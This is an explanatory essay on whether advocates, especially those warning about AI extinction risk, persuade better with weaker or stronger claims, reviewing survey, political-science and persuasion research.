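# Weaker Claims and Stronger Claims in Public Advocacy: Which Moves People to Act?

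## What does it mean to water down a message?

Public advocacy is the attempt to get the public, or the officials who answer to it, to act on a problem. Advocates who believe a problem is extreme have to decide how much of that belief to express. The stronger claim is more severe, confident or demanding, and is usually closer to what the advocate thinks. The weaker claim gives up some severity, confidence or ambition so that more people will accept it. Climate campaigners, public health officials and animal welfare groups have all faced this choice, and people who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) are now arguing over it among themselves.

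Suppose a policy researcher thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, will probably kill everyone if companies build it. She gets ten minutes with a legislator and tells him that AI might help terrorists make a biological weapon. She believes that too, so she has not lied. He can agree with her without deciding whether AI threatens everyone's survival, but he leaves without knowing that she thinks it does.

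*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes a dinner much like this. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book on why superintelligence would kill everyone, had urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was the bigger worry, and that it could start in as little as three years. Soares uses the story to argue for blunt speech. One dinner is weak evidence for that, but it does show that a speaker can misjudge which claim the listener is ready to accept.

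### Four changes that share a name

People use "watering down" to describe at least four different changes. The researcher's full view contains a claim about the world and a demand, which is what the message asks the audience or the government to do. Each row after the first changes only one thing.

| Version | What the researcher says |
|---|---|
| Full strength | Superintelligence will probably kill everyone, so governments should forbid companies to build it. |
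| Lower severity | Superintelligence will probably cause disasters that kill many people, so governments should forbid companies to build it. |
| Lower confidence | There is a small chance that superintelligence kills everyone, so governments should forbid companies to build it. |
| Different harm | Terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons, so governments should forbid companies to build superintelligence. |
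| Smaller demand | Superintelligence will probably kill everyone, so companies should file a safety report every year. |

Lowering the severity is logically the least objectionable of these. "Many people will die" follows from "everyone will die", so the milder claim is at least as probable. The difference can be large, as with nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite two estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, and the chance that nuclear war brings an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so a war from which people recover after several millennia does not count. On Ord's figures, a speaker who warns of nuclear war without mentioning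 the end of humanity makes a claim that is fifty times as probable, and says nothing false.

Expressing less confidence in a claim is trickier. "There is at least a small chance" follows from "probably", but someone who thinks the chance is large misreports her view if she says "there is a small chance". Speakers often avoid this with a conditional. Soares gives the example of someone who believes the danger is substantial and says it deserves attention "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small". That sentence doesn't state the speaker's own estimate, though most listeners will guess that it is low. It is also unclear whether the change persuades anyone. One reader replied to Soares that people regularly hear appeals to tiny chances of enormous harm and have learned to ignore them.

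Replacing one harm with another hardly counts as weakening a message, because neither claim implies the other and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. A legislator worried about terrorists might fund checks on who orders synthetic DNA, but these would not restrain an AI system acting on its own. The substitute is often a proximate harm, happening now or soon to identifiable people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) include job disruption, damage to relationships and mental health among these harms, and contrast them with extinction narratives as a way to mobilise the public.

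A demand is neither true nor false, so an advocate can weaken it without saying anything she doesn't believe. Soares's example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and to ask for strong regulation. The legislature passed a softened version, which the governor vetoed. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares concluded instead that politicians had never understood the bill to be about extinction, though he concedes that the episode fits both readings.

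The last row of the table sounds absurd because an annual report is a strange response to probable extinction. This suggests why speakers seldom make one change alone. An advocate who has decided to ask for the report will feel some pressure to weaken the claim to match.

### Leaving out a premise

An advocate can also shorten an argument without changing its conclusion. The best-known dispute over this concerns longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, came to work on extinction risk through longtermism, and they presented the work to others the same way, starting with longtermism.

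In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Scott Alexander (2022) criticized the longtermist pitch for asking people to value their descendants in the year 30,000 as highly as themselves before mentioning AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Yet the people making the pitch expected those dangers within decades. Alexander cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If you are under about fifty, he wrote, unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know, and nobody needs a theory about future generations to object to that. Starting with the near-term danger also focuses the argument on what matters, whether the danger is real.

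Alexander doubted that the longtermist premise changed much in practice. To make the two outlooks disagree, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who counts only the living is then indifferent, while a longtermist, who also counts everyone who would never be born, prefers to prevent the war. Alexander argued that real choices are almost never so evenly balanced.

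None of the four changes occurs here. Everyone still dies, with the same probability and from the same cause, and the speaker asks for the same thing. If anything, the message is harsher, and Alexander called his wording deliberately inflammatory.

The manoeuvre is legitimate only if the conclusion stands without the missing premise, and Shulman and Thornley test that with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Their set of measures for the United States government, which includes prototype vaccines, nuclear safeguards and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that the measures lower the chance of a global catastrophe, an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points. Fewer than 9 billion people are alive, so each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, the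 measures would save an expected 181,500 lives. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years' discounting at 7% a year. About four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

So the spending is still worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. The weakest part of the argument is the figure of 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar but do not derive. Their second reason for leaving longtermism out of government policy is that it would demand too much. If the loss of all future people would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on the living for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out.

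In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Eli Lifland (2022) replied to Alexander and others by considering a different conclusion, that someone who cares only about people alive today should put extinction risk above every other cause. He roughly estimated that saving one life costs $375 through work on AI risk, $1,000 through work on biological risk and $4,500 through global health charities such as those that hand out bed nets. He put animal welfare work at $450 for the equivalent of a human life. Lifland trusted these estimates only to within a factor of ten or a hundred, which is too imprecise to rank the causes.

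The demand "Governments should spend much more on this" therefore does not need the premise, but "You should work on this before anything else" may. Lifland thought it somewhat dishonest to recruit people with an argument that leaves the premise out. A commenter replied that ordinary people choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages would not consult a table of costs. That is probably true of listeners, but it does not address Lifland's worry about whether the speaker's argument holds.

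The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, raised another difficulty in a comment on Alexander's post. Supporters may not need a premise today but may still need it to decide what to do when the facts change. People who cut down on meat for their health may eat less beef and more chicken, which doesn't help animals. People who join a cause because AI might kill them within ten years may drift away if progress slows. MacAskill had himself watered down a claim, in the ordinary sense. Strong longtermism holds that protecting future generations should be *the* key moral priority of our time, but he preferred to promote the claim that it is *a* key priority. He was more confident in the weaker claim and thought it supported the same actions most of the time.

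### What the framing tests measured

MacAskill thought it unclear which phrase the public would like better, and cited early message tests in which the two ideas did about equally well. Longtermism did worse in later tests. In *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) reported three pilot surveys that asked people to rate how much they liked various causes and ideas on a seven-point scale.

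In one survey, about 2,100 American adults saw a name, a description, or both. Longtermism did badly in all three conditions, and respondents most often picked it as the item they liked least. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well throughout. Another survey gave about 1,200 British adults names and descriptions together. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. But 4.75 is above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical respondent was lukewarm rather than hostile.

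These results support Alexander's advice about the word but provide less evidence about his argument. The description of longtermism mentioned a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away" and named no danger, while the description of catastrophic risk listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. Respondents were therefore comparing an abstract idea with a list of concrete threats, rather than a case for action that included the premise with one that left it out.

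The remaining survey came closer to testing watered-down messages. About 1,400 American adults rated eight causes, each in a moderate or a "controversial" wording that Rethink Priorities assigned at random. The moderate wording for AI was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, while the controversial one was about how AI could threaten humanity with extinction. People generally liked the controversial wordings less. The gap was large for factory farming and for the welfare of digital minds, but there was no apparent gap for pandemics, even though the controversial wording mentioned the destruction of humanity. Rethink Priorities suggests that Covid-19 may have made such language sound less alarmist. It also warns that the paired wordings differed in several ways, so the survey cannot show whether the word "extinction" or something else put people off.

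Intuition does not seem to be a good substitute for testing. Rethink Priorities opened prediction markets on six of its results before publishing them, and traders got four wrong. They gave a 72% chance that British respondents would prefer effective giving to AI safety.

### Who believes, who acts, and whether it is enough

People may like a phrase without believing the claim it makes, and even those who believe the claim may not act on it. The researcher in the legislator's office therefore has to find out separately whether people like the phrase, believe the claim, and act on it.

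The advocate needs to know which version the legislator will believe. That depends partly on discrepancy, which Huang (2020) defines as the difference between the position a message advocates and the position the receiver starts from. If the legislator puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2% and she says 50%, the discrepancy is 48 points. If she says 10%, it is 8. The discrepancy of a statement therefore varies with the listener. At Soares's dinner, the official already held a stronger view than the guests dared to express, so the cautious statement was the discrepant one.

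Belief also depends on source credibility, which is how expert and how trustworthy the listener thinks the speaker is. The textbook chapter *Credibility* traces the distinction between expertise and trustworthiness to Aristotle. A legislator, for example, may grant that an AI researcher knows the subject and still wonder about her motives. According to *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of research, more credible speakers generally persuade better, though under some conditions high credibility makes them less persuasive.

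He may agree with her and still not act, because he may care more about something else. Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, whichever side they take. In another poll of British adults, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% would report AI as a risk, against 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons. The poll followed a similar one by YouGov in 2023, so it doesn't show what people think now. The low figure for AI is surprising, given that AI safety was among the best-liked items on the list in the British survey. The samples and questions were different, and the most likely explanation is that people can approve of work on a problem they seldom think about.

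Demands also differ in adequacy, meaning how much of the danger would go away if the audience met them. A demand can be well worth meeting and still leave most of the danger in place. Using Ord's estimates, Shulman and Thornley put the risk of a global catastrophe over the next decade at about 1.85%. Their $400 billion of measures would reduce that by 0.1 percentage points on the cautious assumption, about a twentieth of the total, and by 0.5 points on the assumption they think more likely, a little over a quarter. The legislator who hears about terrorists and funds DNA checks has believed the researcher and acted on what she told him, but the danger that brought her to his office is as large as before.

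## When can a small convinced audience achieve more than a large lukewarm one?

The legislator funded DNA checks because he accepted the weaker claim. If the researcher had told him everything she believed, he would probably have been harder to convince, but he might have done much more once convinced. An advocate who addresses the public faces the same trade-off. The number of people who act on a message equals the number it reaches, times the share who accept it, times the share of those who then act.

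The figures below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that fewer people accept a claim as it gets stronger, and that those who accept the stronger claim are more willing to act.

| | Weaker claim | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who accept the claim | 50% | 10% |
| Share of those who act | 1% | 10% |
| People who act | 5,000 | 10,000 |

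The stronger claim produces 10,000 active supporters because 10% of the 100,000 people it convinces act, while the weaker claim convinces 500,000 people but produces only 5,000 active supporters because 1% of them act. Since the weaker claim convinces five times as many people, the stronger one produces more active supporters only if its believers are more than five times as likely to act. If 5% of them acted, the two claims would tie, and at 3% the weaker claim would win by 5,000 to 3,000.

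The two claims may also reach different numbers of people. If the stronger claim reaches half as many because editors think it too wild to print, the two are again equally effective. But the stronger claim's advantage grows if alarming news reaches more people than sober news.

The table also assumes that hearing the stronger claim makes people do more than the same people would have done after hearing the weaker one. When the weaker claim is a less severe version of the stronger one, and so follows from it, the 100,000 people who accept the stronger claim should be among the 500,000 who accept the weaker. They may simply be the sort of people who join campaigns, in which case a tenth of them would have acted on the weaker claim too. That makes 10,000 people before counting anyone else, so the stronger claim would have no advantage.

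People who reject a message can also campaign against it, and more people reject the stronger claim. If 1% of them campaign in each case, the weaker claim creates 5,000 opponents, as many as its supporters, while the stronger claim creates 9,000, which is 1,000 fewer than its supporters. But if the stronger claim annoys people so much that 2% of those who reject it campaign against it, it creates 18,000 opponents. That is 8,000 more than its supporters, so the advocate would have done better not to campaign.

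### From supporters to results

Active supporters matter only for what they achieve. A campaign's expected effect is its chance of winning its demand multiplied by how much meeting that demand would reduce the risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small demand has a 30% chance of success and would cut the risk by 5%, while a large demand has a 5% chance and would cut it by 40%. On average, the small demand cuts the risk by 1.5% (30% of 5%) and the large one by 2% (5% of 40%).

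If the large demand's chance of success is 3% rather than 5%, it removes only 1.2 points, and the small demand is the better choice. The two tie at 3.75%. Nobody can forecast a law's chances precisely enough to tell 3% from 5%, so two advocates who agree about the danger and about what each policy would do can still disagree about which to pursue, and neither can easily show that the other is wrong.

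The estimates of adequacy are uncertain, as are Shulman and Thornley's. The calculation also treats each demand separately, although winning a small one may raise or lower support for a larger one later.

An advocate could pair the stronger claim with the small demand, so that 10,000 people rather than 5,000 press for the policy that is easier to win. This works only if people who expect a catastrophe will campaign for a modest remedy.

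How much the number of supporters affects the chance of success depends on how the decision is made. If the million people in the example vote in a referendum, the weaker claim starts with 50% of them and the stronger with 10%. Strong conviction helps little here, since each believer has only one vote. If the law requires 8,000 signatures to put a proposal on the ballot, only the stronger claim gets enough. If it requires 20,000, both fail, and the stronger claim's extra 5,000 people make no difference. If a legislator responds to whoever writes, donates or votes on the issue, every additional active supporter helps, so the stronger claim does best.

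### People who care a great deal

Political scientists call the people who care most about an issue its issue public. *Attitude Strength*, by Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, measures its size as the share of Americans who say that the issue is extremely important to them personally. These people are the most likely to write to their representatives, volunteer for campaigning organisations and vote on the issue. Personal importance affects votes and donations much more than perceived national importance does, so someone can think climate change is a grave problem for the country and still do nothing about it.

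The issue public for global warming has usually been about 15% of American adults, though it reached 26% in 2020 and stood at 21% in 2024. Milder support is much more common. The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) reports that in April 2026, 58% of registered voters said they would prefer a candidate who supports action on global warming, and 14% preferred one who opposes it. The surveys differ in date and sample, but the 58% group is nearly three times the size of the 2024 issue public. A campaign that could win over only one of these groups should choose the issue public if its members are more than about three times as likely to act. The issue public can also include passionate opponents of climate policy, though, so some of its members will be against the campaign.

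Passionate supporters also stay committed longer. Krosnick (1990), in *Government policy and citizen passion*, found that attitudes people consider personally important resist change and stay stable for long periods. The table above counts only a single burst of action. If the stronger claim's 10,000 supporters stay active for five years and the weaker claim's 5,000 lose interest after one year, the stronger claim's advantage grows from twofold to tenfold.

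Lukewarm agreement may be worth even less than a poll suggests. Howe and Krosnick, in *The Psychology of Public Opinion*, review evidence that an opinion on policy may influence someone's vote only if it is strong. Zaller, a political scientist known for arguing that the public takes many of its opinions from elites, later wrote that his theory had left out issue publics, the groups of people who care strongly about a particular issue, and understated the force of opinions that elites cannot easily shape. Some of the 50% who accept a weaker claim may be repeating what a politician they like said last week, and could drop it as quickly as they picked it up.

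People who care more about an issue do act more, which favours the small convinced audience, but this does not show that a stronger message would make people care. Krosnick traces membership of issue publics to self-interest, social identity and cherished values. Most Americans belong to very few of these publics. A parent whose child has asthma may join the one for air pollution without hearing any campaigner's estimate of the death toll.

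One study that Howe and Krosnick describe comes closer to testing a message. Women who supported legal abortion received a letter saying that politicians were working to restrict it, which made them more likely to give money to an organisation that promised to resist. A threat of losing rights was more effective than an opportunity to gain them, and people who already thought an issue personally important were especially likely to respond to threats. That is encouraging for advocates who warn of danger, but these women already knew what they stood to lose, whereas an advocate who warns of an unfamiliar catastrophe must first establish what people stand to lose.

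Howe and Krosnick note that people can vote on an issue only if they see the candidates as taking clear and different positions on it. When both candidates are vague, even people who care strongly about the issue have to rely on letters, donations and protest until one candidate takes a clear position.

Gun owners who oppose restrictions are the standard American example of an organised minority that beats a majority. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School, a bill to widen background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate, although polls found that about nine in ten Americans favoured wider checks. The usual explanation is that opponents of gun control choose candidates based on that issue, while most supporters of background checks choose based on other issues, and that groups such as the National Rifle Association tell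 opponents how their legislators voted.

This is partly right, but the Senate's rules also mattered. The bill won 54 votes to 46 and failed because it needed 60. Supporters of gun control also don't seem indifferent. In a July 2025 survey (Environmental Voter Project, 2025), 30% of respondents called reducing gun violence extremely important to them personally, compared with 22% for climate change, 18% for immigration reform and 16% for abortion. People who own guns for protection may also want less gun violence, so the question does not separate the two sides. Still, the result suggests that caring about an issue is not enough without an organisation that can turn concern into votes.

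An intense minority can also pull policy away from what everyone else wants. Claassen (2013) objects that optimistic accounts of issue publics leave out inequalities in political voice, because active citizens may hold different preferences from inactive ones. The people most easily roused by a stronger claim may likewise want something different from what the advocate wants.

### How much is majority support worth?

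The weaker claim's main advantage is that more people accept it, so its value depends on how far governments do what most people want. Howe and Krosnick conclude that public opinion generally affects policy. They cite several studies, including one from 1983 by Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, which found that policy often changes after opinion shifts.

Page later reached a bleaker view in a 2014 analysis with Martin Gilens of 1,779 national policy issues from 1981 to 2002, which the USC Bedrosian Center's *Effect of Average American on U.S. Government's Policies* summarises. They estimated the influence of average citizens, economic elites and organised interest groups separately. Elites and business groups had a strong influence, while average citizens had a "near-zero" and statistically insignificant one. If that is right, winning the lukewarm approval of half the country achieves very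 little.

Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, challenges Gilens and Page's inference by pointing out that the rich and the average citizen usually want the same things. When a policy that both groups support passes, the result doesn't show which of them the government was listening to. Bashir ran a simulation and concluded that Gilens and Page's test could badly underestimate the influence of people in the middle. He also looked at cases where the two groups disagreed. According to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, average Americans got their way in those cases about as often as elites did. Gilens and Page replied with a paper contesting the simulation.

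The political scientist Peter Enns, quoted in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens"?* (2026), attributes Gilens's core result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses when one looks at the groups separately. Enns believes his own work overturns the conclusion that average citizens have little or no independent influence. The "near-zero" estimate is therefore contested, and advocates should not treat it as established fact.

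Even if Gilens and Page were right, their result would not make the case for the stronger claim. They compared people by income and counted who favoured each policy, so their analysis offers little evidence on whether 10,000 passionate citizens have more influence than 500,000 lukewarm ones. In their account, rich people and organised interests win, and a campaign may convince many people who are neither rich nor part of an organised interest.

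### Issues nobody is watching

Small groups seem to do best when an issue gets little public attention. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, examines the rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another whose managers object. Takeovers can eliminate thousands of jobs, but the public rarely notices the rules that govern them. Political parties mostly stay out of the issue too, and organised managers get the rules they want. Culpepper attributes this to the managers' superior lobbying and legislators' deference, rather than to campaign donations.

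A Dutch committee on company law shows how a small convinced group can get what it wants. The book review *Quiet politics* (2011) explains that the committee's results looked like a failure but suited the managers who dominated it, because they kept their defences against takeovers. The review stresses that, in Culpepper's argument, tools like this committee are decisive only while an issue has low salience. His contrasting case is executive pay, which he covers in a chapter on "noisy politics". Howe and Krosnick similarly report research showing that public opinion has an especially strong influence on salient issues and can even outweigh pressure from interest groups.

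This gives some support to the idea that a few people can beat many, but these few were unusual. The managers won because they had expertise, access and a direct stake in the outcome, not because a frightening message had convinced them. Campaigners without expertise, access or a direct stake would have trouble copying them, particularly against an industry with all three.

An advocate therefore has to decide whether she wants the issue to stay quiet. If she needs a technical change that few people oppose, such as a reporting standard, a private meeting and a modest claim may be enough, and publicity could alert her opponents. If companies would lose a great deal from her demand, they have the advantage in private and she needs the public. Her message can affect whether the issue stays quiet. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a journal issue that builds on Culpepper,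 argues that salience is socially constructed and not a fixed property of a policy area. A stronger claim might draw public attention to an issue, but she would then need broad support, which stronger claims tend to lack.

### The 3.5% rule

Campaigners who hope that a small minority will be enough often cite the "3.5% rule", which comes from research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. As usually stated, the rule is that no government has survived once 3.5% of the population mobilised against it at a peak event. In the invented example, that would be 35,000 people out of a million on the streets at once, far more than either claim would mobilise.

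The rule is based on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all with "maximalist" demands, according to the Commons Library, an online collection for activists. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth defines such campaigns as attempts to remove a country's leaders or create an independent state, and counts 628 of them up to 2019. The rule doesn't cover movements that want their government to pass a law. A dictator falls when soldiers and officials stop obeying him, and a huge crowd may persuade them that he is finished. An elected government facing a huge crowd can wait for the next election or give the crowd part of what it wants.

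Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the 3.5% figure a descriptive statistic about past movements and warns that reaching it without broader public support does not guarantee success. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. The Center for American Progress reports a second exception, Brunei in 1962. Reaching 3.5% has not been necessary either, since most successful nonviolent mass movements never did.

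The figure also does not show that 3.5% of a population can prevail against the rest. Chenoweth says that participants usually have much broader support among people who stay at home. A movement that gets one person in thirty onto the streets has probably already won over a large part of the country. If so, the historical record may be as much evidence for the power of broad acceptance as for that of intense commitment, but most of those countries have no polls that could settle the question.

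Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) adds two complaints. The first is that the crowd estimates come from accounts of very different movements, in different periods, languages and media. The second is that the rule leaves out the conditions that allow so many people to protest peacefully. Those conditions, such as a hated ruler or a collapsing economy, might explain both the crowd and the victory. Chenoweth likewise thinks that organisation, momentum and strategic leadership are probably as important as size, and often come before it.

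The 3.5% figure has nevertheless spread well beyond its original subject. Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement that began in Britain, adopted it for a campaign to change policy in a democracy. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* criticises this choice sympathetically. The Center for American Progress states that the data contain more than 300 cases in which change occurred with 3.5% or less of the population mobilised. That looks like a misreading, since the original data covered only 323 campaigns, including failures.

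For the United States, the threshold would be about 12 million people. Chenoweth's team estimates that 2 to 4.8 million people, or roughly 0.6% to 1.4% of the population, joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump on June 14, 2025 (Harvard Kennedy School, 2025). Those protests were among the largest in the country's history. Reaching the threshold would take more than double that turnout, which a campaign on a less familiar issue would be unwise to plan on.

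### The 25% tipping point

Another popular number comes from a laboratory game in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met in random pairs. Both saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Players saw only their own choices and their partner's. Every group soon settled on a single name.

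The researchers then sent in confederates who always used a different name, regardless of the consequences. In five groups, the confederates made up 21% of the players or less. The old name survived in all five, and by the last round only 6% of the ordinary players, on average, were using the new one. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25% to 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the ordinary players switched. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

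In the model that Centola and colleagues matched to the experiment, a quarter of the group can convert the rest because a few players happen to hear the new name unusually often. Players remember about 12 recent meetings and choose the name that would have paid best in them. If a quarter of the group always uses the new name, a player typically hears it about three times in 12 and keeps the old one. But about 1.4% of players hear it at least seven times by chance, and they switch. Everyone else then hears the new name a little more often, so more of them switch. With a minority of 21%, only about 0.5% of players hear it that often, and they tend to change back before enough others join them.

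The threshold depends on the details of the game. It rises if players have longer memories, for example, but stays well below half. Earlier theories and field observations had suggested anything from 10% to 40%, and Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25% to be a universal value. The title of the Annenberg School for Communication's press release, *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, greatly overstates what an experiment with ten groups naming faces can show.

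Policy campaigns differ from the game in a more basic way. The players wanted to match their partners and didn't care which name won, so once enough people used the new name, the rest had a reason to switch. A coal company gains nothing by agreeing with climate campaigners, however many there are. The researchers acknowledge that emotional attachment to existing behaviour can add resistance. When they gave simulated players a bias towards the established name, the minority needed to change it grew only slightly, but those players still wanted to match and had no business to lose if the name changed.

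"Committed" is also a strict standard, since the confederates used the new name every time and never gave in. In the invented example, a quarter of the population would be 250,000 people that committed, but only 10,000 people act on the stronger claim, and only 5,000 of the 500,000 who accept the weaker claim act on it.

The result may apply better to habits of speech within a profession. Centola and colleagues note that it fits research on organisations, where membership is clear and people gain by coordinating with one another. Experts' reluctance to speak openly about an extreme danger could be a convention of this sort, if each of them keeps quiet mainly because the others do. At Soares's dinner, one guest who spoke bluntly might have made it easier for the next to do so.

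## Does a stronger claim persuade people less?

The invented example of the million listeners rests on the assumption that fewer people accept a claim as it gets stronger. That is probably right, but the number of people who accept a claim doesn't measure how far it moves people. Someone can reject a claim and still change her mind because of it. For example, if she thinks adults need eight hours of sleep and a scientist tells her that two are enough, she may decide that he is exaggerating but that six would be enough.

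### The sleep experiment

Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko (1966) tested this question in *Communicator Discrepancy, Source Credibility, and Opinion Change*. Students read a text that recommended a number of hours of sleep per night, from eight down to zero. People usually start out believing that about eight hours is right, so the eight-hour text asked for almost no change in opinion and the zero-hour text asked for the largest possible change. Bochner and Insko told some students that the author was a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, and others that he was the director of a YMCA.

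When students thought the YMCA director had written the text, opinion change rose and then fell as the recommendation became more extreme. When they thought the physiologist had written it, opinion change rose over nearly the whole range. Bochner and Insko had expected opinion change to fall eventually for both writers. They thought earlier researchers had found that experts persuaded people more as their claims became more extreme only because the researchers hadn't tested extreme enough claims.

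The result only partly supports them. Nemecek (1985) points out in *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change* that the physiologist's curve had a significant linear trend but no significant bend. Attitude change dropped sharply at the most extreme recommendation, no sleep at all, but the drop does not appear to have been statistically significant. People know from experience that they can't live without sleep, so even a Nobel Prize winner would probably struggle to convince them otherwise.

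Dissonance theory, on which the experiment was based, explains why the speaker matters so much. It holds that people feel uncomfortable when someone they respect disagrees with them. They can relieve the discomfort by changing their own opinion, changing the speaker's, finding others who agree with them, or deciding that the speaker doesn't know what he is talking about. A student reading a text alone in a laboratory can't argue with its author or consult friends, so she can only change her own opinion or dismiss the author. The further the claim is from what she believes, the more uncomfortable she will be, and she will choose whichever option is easier. She can dismiss a YMCA director's views on sleep more easily than a Nobel laureate's.

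Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963) had already tested this idea with poetry in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*. Students ranked stanzas from obscure poems, then read an essay praising one they had ranked low. The essay was credited to either T. S. Eliot or a student at a teachers' college. According to Nemecek, when the source was Eliot, who was highly credible, opinion change increased from small to moderate discrepancies and did not decrease significantly after that. When the source was the less credible student, it peaked at a moderate discrepancy.

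Aronson and his co-authors tried to reconcile two earlier findings. Hovland, Harvey and Sherif found in 1957 that a message worked best when it differed moderately from the audience's own opinion, while Zimbardo found in 1960 that the message that differed most worked best. But Zimbardo had told his participants that the opposing opinion came from a close friend, whereas the speaker in the 1957 study was neutral or anonymous. Both findings can be right if a speaker's credibility determines how extreme a message can be before people dismiss it.

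A more recent experiment partly supports the theory. *The comparative statics and dynamics of beliefs* (2008) reports measurements of 95 people's beliefs every 77 milliseconds as they considered criminal sentencing and a tuition increase. Only for sentencing does the paper report that belief change rose steadily with discrepancy when the source was highly credible, but not when the source had low credibility.

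### A formula for dismissal

A simple formula reproduces the general pattern:

change = d × (1 − d/D)

Here d is the discrepancy, and D is the discrepancy at which the listener dismisses the speaker entirely. The part in brackets is the share of d that the listener moves. It is near 1 for a claim close to her own view and falls to zero at D. Beyond D the formula gives a negative number, which would mean she moves away from the speaker, so the table puts the change at zero. The table is for a listener who starts at eight hours of sleep, with D set to 6 for the less credible speaker and 16 for the more credible one.

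| Hours recommended | Discrepancy (d) | Change if D = 6 | Change if D = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.8 hours | 0.9 hours |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 3 | 5 | 0.8 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 2 | 6 | none | 3.8 hours |
| 0 | 8 | none | 4.0 hours |

Change always peaks when d is half of D. For the less credible speaker, the peak is at a recommendation of five hours. For the more credible one, it is at zero hours, the end of the scale, so a more extreme recommendation always moves the listener further. These numbers illustrate the pattern and are not fitted to Bochner and Insko's data. For example, the right-hand column lacks the drop at zero hours that their data show.

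The more credible speaker moves the listener 94% of the way to his recommendation when he recommends seven hours, but only half of the way when he recommends none. By the usual standard of whether people agree with the message, the second recommendation does much worse. But it leaves her thinking that four hours are enough, rather than about seven.

The researcher in the legislator's office can move him further with the stronger claim, but only if D, the distance at which he would dismiss her, is large enough. He estimates 2%, so her possible claims of 10% and 50% are 8 and 48 points away. If D is 64 points, the formula predicts that he moves 7 points after the weaker claim and 12 after the stronger one. If D is 50 points, he moves nearly 7 points after the weaker claim and only 2 after the stronger one. The two claims move him equally when D equals the sum of the two discrepancies, which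 is 56 points here. She can't measure D that precisely, and probably has only a vague sense of whether he takes her seriously.

The stronger claim can also raise the average estimate of a risk more than the weaker one does, even when most people ignore it. Suppose 100 listeners all put the risk at 2%. If 20 of them accept a claim of 50% and the other 80 don't change their minds, the average rises by 9.6 percentage points. If all 100 accept a claim of 10%, it rises by only 8. An advocate who needs people to write letters might still prefer 20 very worried people, while one who needs votes might prefer 100 slightly worried ones.

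Laboratory results probably overstate somewhat how well stronger claims persuade, because the students couldn't look for people who agreed with them, as members of the public can. Someone who disagrees with an alarming article online can quickly find many comments mocking it, and reading those may be more comfortable than changing her mind.

### Is there a peak at all?

Some studies found no sign that people dismiss extreme claims. *Communicator-Credibility and Communication-Discrepancy as Determinants of Opinion Change* (Choo, 1960) reviewed early experiments and concluded that people generally changed their opinions more when a message was further from their own view. Hovland and Pritzker, for example, got this result with authoritative speakers and factual topics such as electricity from atomic power.

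*Models of Attitude Change in the Passive Communication Paradigm* (Cohen, 1971) describes an experiment in which participants got to know five members of an imaginary drama club through written sketches and short videotaped self-portraits. Each member then described the other four, making twenty messages in all, and participants rated all five members again after each message. On average, participants moved a constant fraction of the distance between their own view of a person and the view in the message, so messages further from their own view moved them more. The fraction did not depend on how much they liked the speaker.

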